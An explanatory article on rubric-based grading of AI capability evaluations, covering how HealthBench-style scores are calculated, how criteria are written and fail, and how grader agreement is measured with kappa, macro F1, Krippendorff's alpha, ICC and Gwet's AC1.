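# Rubric-based grading of AI capability evaluations: grader agreement, consensus and reporting lag

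## What rubric grading is and how a score is produced

Rubric grading is a method of scoring AI outputs that have no single correct answer, such as medical advice, an analysis of a chemical synthesis or a research report. People who know the field write a rubric, which is a list of criteria that each describe something a good answer should contain or avoid. A grader decides whether the output fits each description, and the points attached to the criteria it fits add up to a score. The grader can be a person or a language model, and a language model used this way is called an LLM judge.

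Education researchers studied how to design and score rubrics for decades before AI developers adopted them. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which describes a software framework for rubric grading, takes the distinction between holistic and analytic rubrics from that research. With a holistic rubric, the grader gives one overall mark. With an analytic rubric, the grader judges each criterion separately, often simply as met or not met. Evaluators running large AI evaluations have good reason to prefer analytic rubrics, because separate verdicts let them find which criteria graders disagree on, which an overall mark hides.

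### Where answer keys and automatic tests stop

A program can grade a multiple-choice exam by comparing each chosen letter with an answer key, and it can grade computer code by running it against a set of tests. Both methods take few resources and give the same result every time, but they work only where a program can check whether the response succeeded.

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) that uses both answer keys and rubrics. Its Olympiad half has problems whose answer is a number, an algebraic expression or a short phrase. One biology problem describes two experiments on a gene and asks what mainly drives its alternative splicing, and the answer key is "RNA polymerase elongation rate". The Research half has tasks that would take a scientist at least three to five hours. One of them asks how changing certain nitrogen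 atoms in a phthalocyanine, a ring-shaped dye molecule, affects its electronic structure, spectra and reactivity, and how chemists make the altered rings. String comparison can't grade an answer to this task, because two correct answers may be worded very differently, and another may be right about the synthesis but wrong about the spectra. Each research task therefore has a ten-point rubric. For the phthalocyanine task, an answer earns a full point for explaining why the traditional synthesis gives chemists little control over those positions, half a point for mentioning the limits of traditional methods without that detail, and no points for missing them.

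Wang and colleagues at OpenAI describe rubrics as the newer and less precise grading method. They put every research task through at least two independent reviews, while an Olympiad problem needed only one. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad half and 25% on the Research half, but that gap does not only reflect a difference in ability, partly because the Research score depends on where the pass mark is set. A research answer counts as a success if it earns at least seven of the ten points, and a different threshold would give a different percentage from the same grades.

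Some evaluations combine the two methods. In CHI-Bench, one of the health benchmarks that *InclusionMed* (2026) draws on, a run passes only if it clears both a set of workflow checks and a set of rubric checks.

### One evaluation from task to publication

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies rubric grading to conversations about health. It has 5,000 conversations, most of them model-generated, and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from OpenAI's paper and data, and compares HealthBench with its own Chinese medical benchmark. The conversations fall under seven themes, such as emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes, which *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025)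 lists as accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used HealthBench to grade AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. It used the 3,611 English-language HealthBench questions about health problems that a medical professional could feasibly address.

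OpenAI's physicians had already written the criteria and their weights for each conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. One criterion gives 7 points to a response that "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections"; another takes away 8 points from a response that recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. A negative criterion is "met" when the response contains something it should have avoided. About 30% of the criteria in this study were negative.

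Agnoli and colleagues then sent the questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026 and obtained 3,474 overviews long enough to grade.

GPT-4.1, HealthBench's standard LLM judge, made all 41,180 grading decisions, one for each pairing of an overview with a criterion. None of the study's own coders had clinical training, and on a sample of physician-graded examples this judge agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another. Such a judge typically receives the conversation, the response and a single criterion, and returns true or false with a brief reason. The criteria are graded one at a time because, when a judge sees the whole rubric at once, a good impression on one point may influence its verdict on the next, which Rao and Callison-Burch describe as a halo effect.

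When several graders mark the same criterion, evaluators need a rule for combining their verdicts into a consensus grade. *Autorubric* offers a majority vote, a weighted vote, a unanimous vote, and a rule that counts the criterion as met if any grader marks it "met". A standard HealthBench run has only one judge, so it skips this step. But when physicians graded HealthBench responses, they disagreed in 22.5% of the cases analysed in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026).

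The score is the share of available points earned, which was 38.2% for the overviews. They earned 54.2% on the accuracy criteria but only 21.6% on completeness, so they lost points mostly by omitting content that physicians expected. The results were published in October 2026, within weeks of the searches.

### The scoring formula

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out HealthBench's formula in two stages. For one conversation:

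score = (points of all criteria met, positive and negative) ÷ (sum of the positive points alone)

The model's overall score is the plain average over conversations, so a conversation with three criteria counts as much as one with thirty.

In an invented example, a parent asks about a child's fever, and the rubric has four criteria. The response lists the warning signs and explains how to dose by weight, but never asks the child's age. It also says vaguely that "an antibiotic may help if this goes on". Grader A reads this as a recommendation and grader B does not.

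| Criterion | Points | Grader A | Grader B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists the signs that call for urgent care | +5 | met | met |
| Explains how to dose a fever medicine by weight | +3 | met | met |
| Asks how old the child is | +2 | not met | not met |
| Recommends antibiotics without an examination | −4 | met | not met |
| Score | | (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.4 | (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8 |

The graders agree on three of the four criteria, yet one score is double the other. If they had disagreed on the child's age instead, the scores would have differed by 0.2. In general, a single disagreement changes the score by the weight of the disputed criterion divided by the sum of the positive points, so disagreements over large penalties in short rubrics change it most.

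Averaging over thousands of conversations removes much of the grading error if graders err in both directions, but it doesn't correct for a grader who is consistently lenient. Rao and Callison-Burch had two LLM judges apply the same rubrics to the same research reports, on 65 questions with 931 criteria in total. One judge gave OpenAI's research agent an average score of 0.620, and the other gave it 0.771.

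A score can't exceed 1, but it can fall below 0. Ravichandran and colleagues give an example in which a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient who keeps bleeding despite treatment. The rubric has 10 points for telling the clinician within the first two sentences to call for help, −10 for failing to direct them to emergency help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. The response mentions fluids but gives neither the call for help nor the dose, so it gets 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, or −0.12. Omitting the call for help both misses the 10 points and incurs the 10-point penalty. With a prompt call for help, the same response would have scored 17/25, or 0.68.

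Published accounts differ on how negative scores are handled. Ravichandran and colleagues clip each response's score to the range from 0 to 1, so −0.12 becomes 0. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* describes clipping only the final average. If a model scores −0.12 on one conversation and 0.68 on another, its average is 0.34 under the first rule and 0.28 under the second. Clipping only the average is probably the intended rule, since *InclusionMed* describes the same practice for HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark in the family.

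That later benchmark also introduced a correction for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes the correction as subtracting a small constant for each character beyond 2,000 and adding the same amount for each character short of it. The report also applies it to HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, with a larger constant than for HealthBench Professional. On that subset, the report's own model, KMed-31B, wrote answers of about 4,100 characters and scored 25.25 after the correction, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote answers of about 1,700 characters and scored 41.21. Those lengths imply uncorrected scores of roughly 41.7 and 38.9, so the correction reversed the order of the two models. Two HealthBench scores may not be comparable unless their publishers state the subset, the judge, the clipping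 rule and the treatment of length.

In all these variants, strength on some criteria makes up for failure on others. Zheng and colleagues object that a response can then do respectably on scattered points while leaving out the safety check that mattered. Each case in *ClinConsensus* has 30 criteria of equal weight, and their measure gives no credit for the first nine that a response meets. A response that meets 10 of 30 has a pass rate (the share of criteria met) of 33%, but earns only 1/21 of the credit, or about 5%. On the same grades, the 11 models they tested had pass rates between 39.6% and 52.1%, but scored between 17.8% and 32.9% on the stricter measure. The threshold of ten comes from a test in which physicians wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases and other physicians graded them. The average answer met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, which is a reason to be cautious about reading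 a pass rate of 50% as half of what a competent doctor would do.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent grading of the same output gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which a score measures the capability its publishers say it measures. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but always wrong. A thermometer whose readings vary at random can't be valid either, so evaluators have to establish reliability first and then validity.

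Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points to a response that states a dose and says how often to take it. If a response says to take a hundred times the safe dose twice a day, two careful graders will both mark the criterion as met, agreeing perfectly while giving a dangerous answer all 5 points.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens with real rubrics, and opens with the example of a hundredfold dose error. The researchers took answers from a language model, had a second model insert one medical error into each without changing anything else, and scored both versions with the same rubric and judge. On HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, the two versions often received the same score, particularly when nobody writing the rubric could have foreseen the error. A separate experiment on 490 pairs of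 correct and false answers suggests why. On the hardest pairs, only 3.6% of scores were tied under highly specific rubrics, but 39% were tied after the researchers removed the criteria that check particular medical facts.

Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample of 117 pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the planted error would change the patient's diagnosis or management. A valid score should therefore reflect a large majority of the errors, though an unchanged score may be fair for the rest.

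*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) argues that having physicians write the criteria may make them clinically correct but doesn't establish that they measure what they should. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, go further and object to using expert opinion as the standard. They want evaluations to draw on what happened to real patients after treatment, partly because a test built on expert opinion makes it hard to recognise a system that has become better than the experts. Their proposal is demanding, and much of what HealthBench covers, such as whether a response asks for missing details, has no obvious patient outcome to check against. But their concern about recognising systems that surpass the experts applies to any rubric.

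Scoring lag occurs when a rubric or its graders fail to detect a real gain in capability, for instance because the best models already meet almost every criterion. Reporting lag is the time between a model's release and the publication of its graded results.

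## Writing criteria that different graders apply the same way

The people who write a rubric determine much of its reliability, because graders who read a criterion differently will disagree however careful they are. Reliability also depends on the writers' choices about whether to use a rubric at all, whether to split quality into parts, how many grades to allow for each part, and whether to write new criteria for every task.

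### Rubric or pairwise comparison

The main alternative to a rubric is pairwise comparison, in which a grader reads two outputs for the same task and picks the better one. OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, uses this method. Psychologists have argued since the 1920s that people are better at comparing two things than at scoring one on its own. Pairwise comparison also lets graders consider qualities that nobody thought to put in a rubric, such as how persuasive a brief is.

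A preference between two outputs doesn't include a reason, and a win rate depends on the opponent. A memo that beats a bad memo nine times in ten may still be unfit to send to a client. A rubric scores a single output, shows where it lost points, and lets a third party check each verdict.

*JudgmentBench* (2026), a dataset from researchers at Stanford, the data company Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey, compares the two methods on 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task. Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to produce outputs at three levels of quality, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", on six qualities that included analytical depth, precision and nuance. The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either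 scored all three with the rubric or compared the three possible pairs, alternating between methods from task to task. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

The lawyers preferred the output from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons. Their rubric scores ranked the higher level first only 54.2% of the time (counting ties as half), when chance would give 50%. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7 minutes.

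The study's headline figures are much further apart. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. The researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgments on a task before ranking the three levels, which can turn a modest majority into a perfect order. With three levels and no ties, the correlation for a task can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so a single swap changes it a lot. For an evaluator who has only one grader per output, 66.9% against 54.2% is the more useful comparison.

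Much of the advantage of pairwise comparison was associated with length. The higher-level output was longer in 99.3% of the original pairs. The researchers had the model regenerate the weaker outputs to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again. The share who preferred the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of the original advantage over chance was associated with length, and the lawyers would have picked the excellent output about 57% of the time at equal length. Some of the preference for length may be fair, since a longer memo can contain more useful analysis. Still, 57% is not far above what the rubrics achieved on the original outputs, though the two figures come from different mixes of pairs.

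When the researchers compared outputs from different levels on a single criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. The rubrics came with the tasks and were not designed around the six qualities that the researchers later varied. The result is therefore good evidence that these rubrics missed this kind of difference, but weaker evidence about rubrics in general. The intended order was also debatable, since GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent output to the good one in only 69 of 100 trials.

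Pairwise comparison seems better for ranking outputs of similar quality when expert time is short. A rubric is better when evaluators need to know what a system got right or want to judge successive models by the same standard.

### One overall score or separate criteria

Separate criteria show where graders disagree. They also make each judgment simpler, which could increase agreement, but Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found mixed results when they tested this in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. They used school essays and model responses to written instructions, which people had already scored both as a whole and criterion by criterion. They then had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 score the same texts both ways. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores put every pair of outputs in the same order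 and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

On one set of essays, GPT-4o's overall scores agreed with human scores at a tau of 0.437, and agreement was slightly higher on four of the five separate criteria. On two other sets, agreement was higher for the overall score than for most of the separate criteria. Huynh and colleagues suggest this is because the first set's overall rubric required the grader to balance many interlocking considerations, so splitting it up made grading easier, while the other two overall rubrics were already simple. On the responses to instructions, agreement was higher for overall scores (0.536) than for separate yes-or-no questions (0.464 at most, without added examples). These figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers checked overall scores against human overall scores and separate verdicts against human separate verdicts.

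The same three human experts gave each response to an instruction both an overall score and yes-or-no verdicts on the same requirements. More troublingly, the rankings of responses by overall score and by share of "yes" verdicts agreed only to a tau of 0.534. This is probably because the share counts every requirement equally. Weighting the requirements reduces this problem, but the rubric's author must then foresee which one will matter most.

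Splitting guidelines into smaller criteria can also reduce agreement slightly. When Han and Kim (2026) did this with guidelines for grading news summaries in *Agreement Without Alignment*, agreement among five LLM judges fell from 0.577 to 0.556, where 1 is perfect agreement. Separate criteria are therefore most justified when a single score would force graders to weigh several qualities against each other, or when evaluators need to know which qualities fell short.

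### Two, three or more grades

A criterion with two grades, met and not met, has one boundary for graders to disagree about. A middle grade lets graders give credit for a partial answer but adds a second boundary.

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared grading with and without partial credit. The benchmark, from Scale AI, has 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. Nine expert annotators and three LLM judges graded reports from the research agents of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, marking each criterion as satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). The researchers measured agreement with macro F1, which scores how well a judge matches the human graders on each possible verdict and averages the results. They then counted every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" and measured agreement again.

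Agreement between the judges and the experts was 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without better separating good reports from bad ones.

The raw drop in macro F1 overstates the loss of agreement, because the score averages over two verdicts in one case and three in the other. If all verdicts were equally common, a judge guessing at random would score about 0.5 with two grades and 0.33 with three. The best two-grade result, 0.760, fell by nearly 20 points to 0.567 with three grades. Rescaled so that random guessing is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the fall is from 0.52 to 0.35. The judges also had three options throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have settled borderline cases with only two.

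Dropping the middle grade lowered the three agents' scores but did not change their order. Google's agent scored 67.7% with three grades and 61.5% with two, OpenAI's 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity's 56.6% and 48.7%. An evaluator who only wants to rank systems this far apart loses little by using two grades.

Longer scales can record finer differences, but graders may use them differently. Huynh and colleagues chose a measure based on order partly because, in earlier work they cite, LLM judges bunched or shifted their scores relative to people's. A scale with several grades is easier to defend when each grade has its own description, as in the phthalocyanine rubric. Two yes-or-no criteria worth half a point each can often achieve the same effect and are a sensible default.

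### General or task-specific criteria

A general criterion, such as "supports its claims with evidence", can be reused for any task of the same type, and its scores are roughly comparable across tasks. A task-specific criterion names what a particular answer has to contain, so an expert must write a new one for each task. Graders then need less expertise themselves, and they can catch factual errors that they would miss with general criteria, as Farrow and colleagues found with medical answers.

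It is less clear whether task-specific criteria also make graders agree more. The closest evidence in Huynh and colleagues' experiments comes from cutting the sample essays in the overall rubrics to three. This lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people under two general rubrics and raised it under a task-specific one. But only the samples in the general rubrics came with explanations, so the difference may not be due to the type of rubric.

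Task-specific criteria carry a risk of their own. An author who has one good answer in mind may write criteria that penalise another.

### Eight ways a rubric can fail

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight failure modes in 85 rubrics from five sources, some written by people and some generated by models. Three experts criticised the rubrics, GPT-5.2 drafted categories from their comments, and the experts revised these over four rounds until they found nothing new to add. Subjective, non-atomic and ungrounded criteria make grading inconsistent. Misaligned and missing criteria make a rubric test the wrong thing. Hackable, low-signal and redundant criteria make the final score less useful.

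The first five examples in the table below come from Qi and colleagues, and the last three are invented. Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader gives each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example | Cohen's kappa | Percent agreement |
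| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subjective | Graders must decide for themselves what a vague word means | 10 points if a summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed" | 0.59 | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | One item bundles several requirements | 10 points for a summary that is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging | 0.54 | 86.7% |
| Ungrounded | Graders lack what they need to check a fact | "Totals are correct" for 30 invoices, with no list of correct totals | 0.73 | 86.7% |
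| Misaligned or rigid | Points depend on something the task didn't ask for | Academic citations in a haiku about winter | 0.57 | 80.0% |
| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the task did ask for | The task is a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and grammar | 0.69 | 86.7% |
| Hackable | Padding earns full marks | One point per source cited, relevant or not | 0.74 | 93.3% |
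| Low signal | Good and bad answers get similar scores | A legal memo earns all its points for having a heading, an introduction and a conclusion | 0.86 | 93.3% |
| Redundant | The same behaviour earns or loses points twice | One criterion for "cites evidence", another for "backs claims with sources" | 0.70 | 86.7% |

Qi and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.64, although the eight values in their table average 0.68. The differences between the rows deserve little weight. Three annotators who labelled ten rubrics and disagreed on one, two or three of them would produce exactly these percentages, so one row may differ from the next by a single rubric.

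The annotators agreed least often on whether a rubric was misaligned or rigid, because they had different thresholds for what counts as too strict. They found this fault in 63.2% of the human-written rubrics and 20.0% of the model-generated ones. Subjective wording was more common in the model-generated rubrics (86.7%) than in the human-written ones (52.6%). People seem to write more specific criteria that are sometimes wrong, while models seem to write broad ones that are hard to apply. The samples were small, and the two groups of rubrics came from different benchmarks, so differences in the tasks may explain part of the contrast.

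Fixing these faults may not improve the final scores by much. On two of the sources, an LLM judge was more likely to disagree with human preferences when a rubric had more faults, but the correlation was only 0.16. Evaluators also can't rely on a model to find the faults yet, because GPT-5.2 correctly identified none of the hackable rubrics in a test set.

### Edits that raise agreement

Huynh and colleagues tested several edits to the criteria for LLM judges. They added three scored examples (one high, one medium and one low), added context about the task, and sent each criterion in a separate request. With all three changes, GPT-4o's agreement with people about word choice in one set of essays rose from 0.439 to 0.554, and agreement on most of the other essay criteria also rose significantly.

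For Llama 3.1, most of the gain in agreement came from asking each question in a separate request, and adding examples sometimes reduced agreement. Separate requests had their largest effect on the responses to instructions, where they raised GPT-4o's agreement from 0.167 to 0.464. When the judges received all the questions together, they were strongly biased towards answering "yes".

The human scores in these experiments came from existing datasets, and only the judge models saw the edited rubrics. The results therefore show how to bring a model's scores closer to existing human scores, but not whether the same edits would help people agree with one another. Both judges are also well behind current models, which may respond less to such edits.

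Sharma and colleagues found a smaller benefit from examples. Adding a few in brackets after a criterion, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, raised two-grade agreement by 1 to 3 points. When a language model expanded the criteria with qualifiers and further examples, agreement fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, not far above random guessing. The researchers attribute the drop to shifts in meaning and emphasis. The experts probably graded against the original wording, in which case every requirement the model added would also have counted as disagreement.

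That explanation fits a result from Han and Kim, who told a model to rewrite whole rubrics without adding anything new and detected no change in agreement with human graders. A model can probably tidy a criterion safely, but a person should check that the requirement hasn't changed.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that good wording had only a small effect on how often HealthBench's physicians disagreed.

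### Rewriting "explains the risks well"

Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for back pain. The rubric offers 10 points if the response "explains the risks well". Two graders agree that the response mentions bleeding but doesn't say how to recognise it. One gives it full marks for mentioning bleeding, while the other gives it nothing because it leaves out the signs.

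The author could replace the criterion with these:

| Criterion | Points |
| --- | --- |
| States that taking ibuprofen with warfarin increases the risk of serious bleeding | +5 |
| Names at least two signs of bleeding that need urgent care (e.g. black stools, vomiting blood) | +3 |
| Says that the risk also applies to ibuprofen bought without a prescription | +2 |
| Says or implies that the combination is safe for a few days | −5 |

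A grader can now judge each criterion by pointing to a sentence in the response or noting that there isn't one. The response that mentions bleeding but not its signs gets partial credit without the need for a middle grade. If many responses fail the second criterion, the developer knows what to fix, which they couldn't tell from a low mark for "explains the risks well". The negative criterion also applies to a response that lists the risks correctly and then dismisses them.

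The new criteria leave out most of what "well" meant. One response opens by telling the user not to take ibuprofen and explains why in two sentences. Another gives the same facts in its ninth paragraph, among less important details. Both get 10 points, although a worried reader could easily miss the warning in the second. Responses also get no credit for anything the rubric's author didn't foresee, such as noticing that the user mentioned a stomach ulcer earlier in the conversation.

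The author could recover some of this by adding another criterion, such as "the warning about bleeding appears in the first three sentences", but that might penalise a response that sensibly begins by asking about symptoms of bleeding. The author could instead keep one overall question, such as whether this user would come away knowing not to take the tablets, and report it separately. Graders will disagree about it more often, but their disagreement won't affect the other verdicts.

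### Whether finer criteria cost validity

A general objection to fine-grained rubrics, illustrated by the warfarin example, is that graders may agree more because they are checking something easier than quality. The many tied criteria in *JudgmentBench* are consistent with this objection, as is the weak match between experts' overall scores and their yes-or-no verdicts in Huynh and colleagues' data. Han and Kim also found that clarifying the criteria on which LLM judges disagreed most made the judges agree more with each other about news summaries, but did not detectably improve their agreement with human experts.

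The objection is much weaker where quality depends on facts. In Farrow and colleagues' study, the highly specific criteria were the ones that told correct answers from false ones, so a vague criterion would not have protected validity. Overall judgments also have a validity problem, since most of the lawyers stopped preferring the excellent memos once the weaker ones were longer.

Specific criteria therefore work well for facts, required steps and dangerous errors, where an expert can say in advance what a good answer contains. They are much less suited to judgment, emphasis and persuasiveness, so answers that differ mainly in those qualities will tend to get similar scores under a rubric with only specific criteria.

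Evaluators can test how much a rubric misses by having experts compare some pairs of outputs without it and checking whether the rubric's total scores rank each pair the same way. Where the rankings differ, the experts' reasons should help show whether the rubric lacks a criterion or the experts just preferred the longer answer.

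## Measuring how far graders agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of verdicts on which two graders match. It can mislead, because two graders who mark nearly everything "met" will match most of the time even if neither reads the responses. Most other measures therefore compare observed agreement with that expected by chance. They differ in how they calculate chance agreement, how many graders they allow, and whether close but different verdicts count as partial agreement.

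### Percent agreement, Cohen's kappa and macro F1

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, work through an example with 100 verdicts from a human and an LLM judge:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human: met | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Human: not met | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Percent agreement is (40 + 30) ÷ 100, or 70%. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects this for chance:

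κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would match if each kept their own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. The human passes 50% and the judge 60%, so both verdicts would be "met" 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time and "not met" 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

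Researchers who work with HealthBench usually report macro F1. For each verdict:

F1 = 2 × (times both graders gave it) ÷ (times the human gave it + times the judge gave it)

This comes to 80 ÷ 110 = 0.73 for "met" and 60 ÷ 90 = 0.67 for "not met". Macro F1 is their plain average, 0.70. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses macro F1 as the main measure because fewer criteria were met than not met, and macro F1 gives both verdicts equal weight. The result is the same if the two graders swap places, as *LiveMedBench* (2026) points out, so neither has to be the reference.

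When two graders have the same pass rate, macro F1 equals (1 + κ) ÷ 2. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians had a kappa of 0.512 and a macro F1 of 0.756, which fits this formula. For graders with equal pass rates, a macro F1 of 0.70 and a kappa of 0.40 describe the same agreement, though the F1 may sound much better.

### More grades, more graders and missing grades

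On a five-point scale, Cohen's kappa treats a 1 against a 2 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements larger penalties:

weighted κ = 1 − (average penalty observed) ÷ (average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty is often the squared distance between the grades, so a 1 against a 5 gets 16 times the penalty of a 1 against a 2. If every disagreement gets the same penalty, the formula gives Cohen's kappa.

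Fleiss' kappa works for any number of graders. It uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa, but observed agreement is the share of grader pairs that match, averaged over outputs. If two of three graders mark a criterion as met, one of the three pairs matches, so that output contributes 1/3. Chance agreement is the square of the graders' combined pass rate plus the square of their combined fail rate. The basic formula requires every output to have the same number of grades.

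Krippendorff's alpha (α) drops that requirement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) ÷ (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha uses whatever pairs of grades exist, so it suits HealthBench's physician verdicts, where two to five physicians graded each case. The evaluator also chooses how far apart any two grades are. If those distances follow the order of the scale, near misses lower alpha less than large disagreements do. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, three LLM judges gave the same score on a five-point scale only 59% of the time, but they were within one point of each other 92% of the time, and alpha was 0.82.

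The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores, such as a response's total points. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from a named source. When the source is the outputs, the formula is:

ICC = (variance between outputs) ÷ (variance between outputs + variance between graders + remaining variance)

With variances of 0.030, 0.005 and 0.015, the ICC is 0.60. A high ICC is good, since it means that scores differ mainly because the outputs do. Researchers also calculate the share of variance that comes from the graders, which should be low. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench verdicts. Some versions of the ICC leave out the variance between graders. They suit an evaluator who only wants to rank outputs, since a consistently harsh grader doesn't change the order.

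| Measure | Number of graders | Type of grade | Missing grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percent agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Any categories | Uses the pairs that exist |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Unordered, such as met or not met | Needs both grades |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Ordered | Needs both grades |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any | Unordered | Needs equal numbers of grades |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any | Any, with a suitable distance | Allows gaps |
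| ICC | Any | Numerical | Depends on the statistical model |
| Macro F1 | Two, or a judge and a reference | Usually met or not met | Needs both grades |

Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated when some grades are missing, but it doesn't correct for why they are missing. If graders skip the hardest outputs, every measure in the table will overstate their agreement on the full set.

The same problem arises when graders may answer "cannot assess". Suppose two graders mark 100 criteria. Both give a verdict on 80 of them and agree on 72. On the other 20, one grader answers "cannot assess" while the other marks ten as met and ten as not met. Agreement is 90% if the evaluator leaves those 20 out, 82% if "cannot assess" counts as "not met", and 72% if it counts as a third category. Rao and Callison-Burch argue that these figures measure three different things, so a paper has to state which one it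 used. Counting "cannot assess" as "not met" also affects scores, because the response loses points on a positive criterion but avoids the penalty on a negative one.

### How the pass rate changes kappa

Suppose two graders have the same pass rate and agree on exactly 90 of 100 verdicts. Their kappa still depends heavily on what the pass rate is. (The table includes AC1, an alternative to kappa that the next part explains.)

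| Pass rate | Both "met" | Graders disagree | Both "not met" | Chance agreement | Kappa | Macro F1 | AC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 45 | 10 | 45 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 85 | 10 | 5 | 82% | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90.5% | −0.05 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

At a pass rate of 50%, chance gives 50% agreement, so the graders' 90% agreement covers 40 of the 50 points above chance. At a pass rate of 90%, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so the graders cover only 8 of the remaining 18 points. At a pass rate of 95%, chance agreement is 90.5%, slightly higher than the graders' 90%, so kappa is negative.

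At a pass rate of 50%, the graders find 45 failures in common, but at 95%, each finds five failures and they have none in common. The same happens with passes when nearly all criteria are "not met".

Published results also show how chance agreement affects kappa. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares an LLM judge with human annotators on 664 rubric items and reports 89.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.76. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), three LLM judges labelled 10,992 items for whether an AI agent had asserted an error as its own. Each pair of judges agreed on 95.4% to 95.9% of items, with a kappa of 0.748 to 0.785. Agreement was about six points higher than in the first study, but kappa was similar because chance agreement was about 82%, compared with 55% in the first.

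*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes judges that had high percent agreement because they gave nearly every output the same label, such as "safe", even though they couldn't reliably tell safe outputs from unsafe ones. It recommends reporting both percent agreement and a chance-corrected measure.

### Gwet's AC1 as a remedy

Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a measure called AC1 to avoid it, and a handbook chapter from AgreeStat presents AC1 as a "paradox-resistant alternative". AC1 has the same formula as kappa but defines chance agreement differently. For two verdicts and an average pass rate of p:

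chance agreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

AC1's estimate of chance agreement is never above 50%, and it shrinks as the pass rate approaches 0% or 100%. AC1 therefore rises slightly from the top of the table above to the bottom, while kappa falls sharply.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend always using AC1. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials, and one question was whether each trial randomised individuals or whole communities. On that question they report 84% agreement, a kappa of 0.04 and an AC1 of 0.88, and they attribute the low kappa to the paradox.

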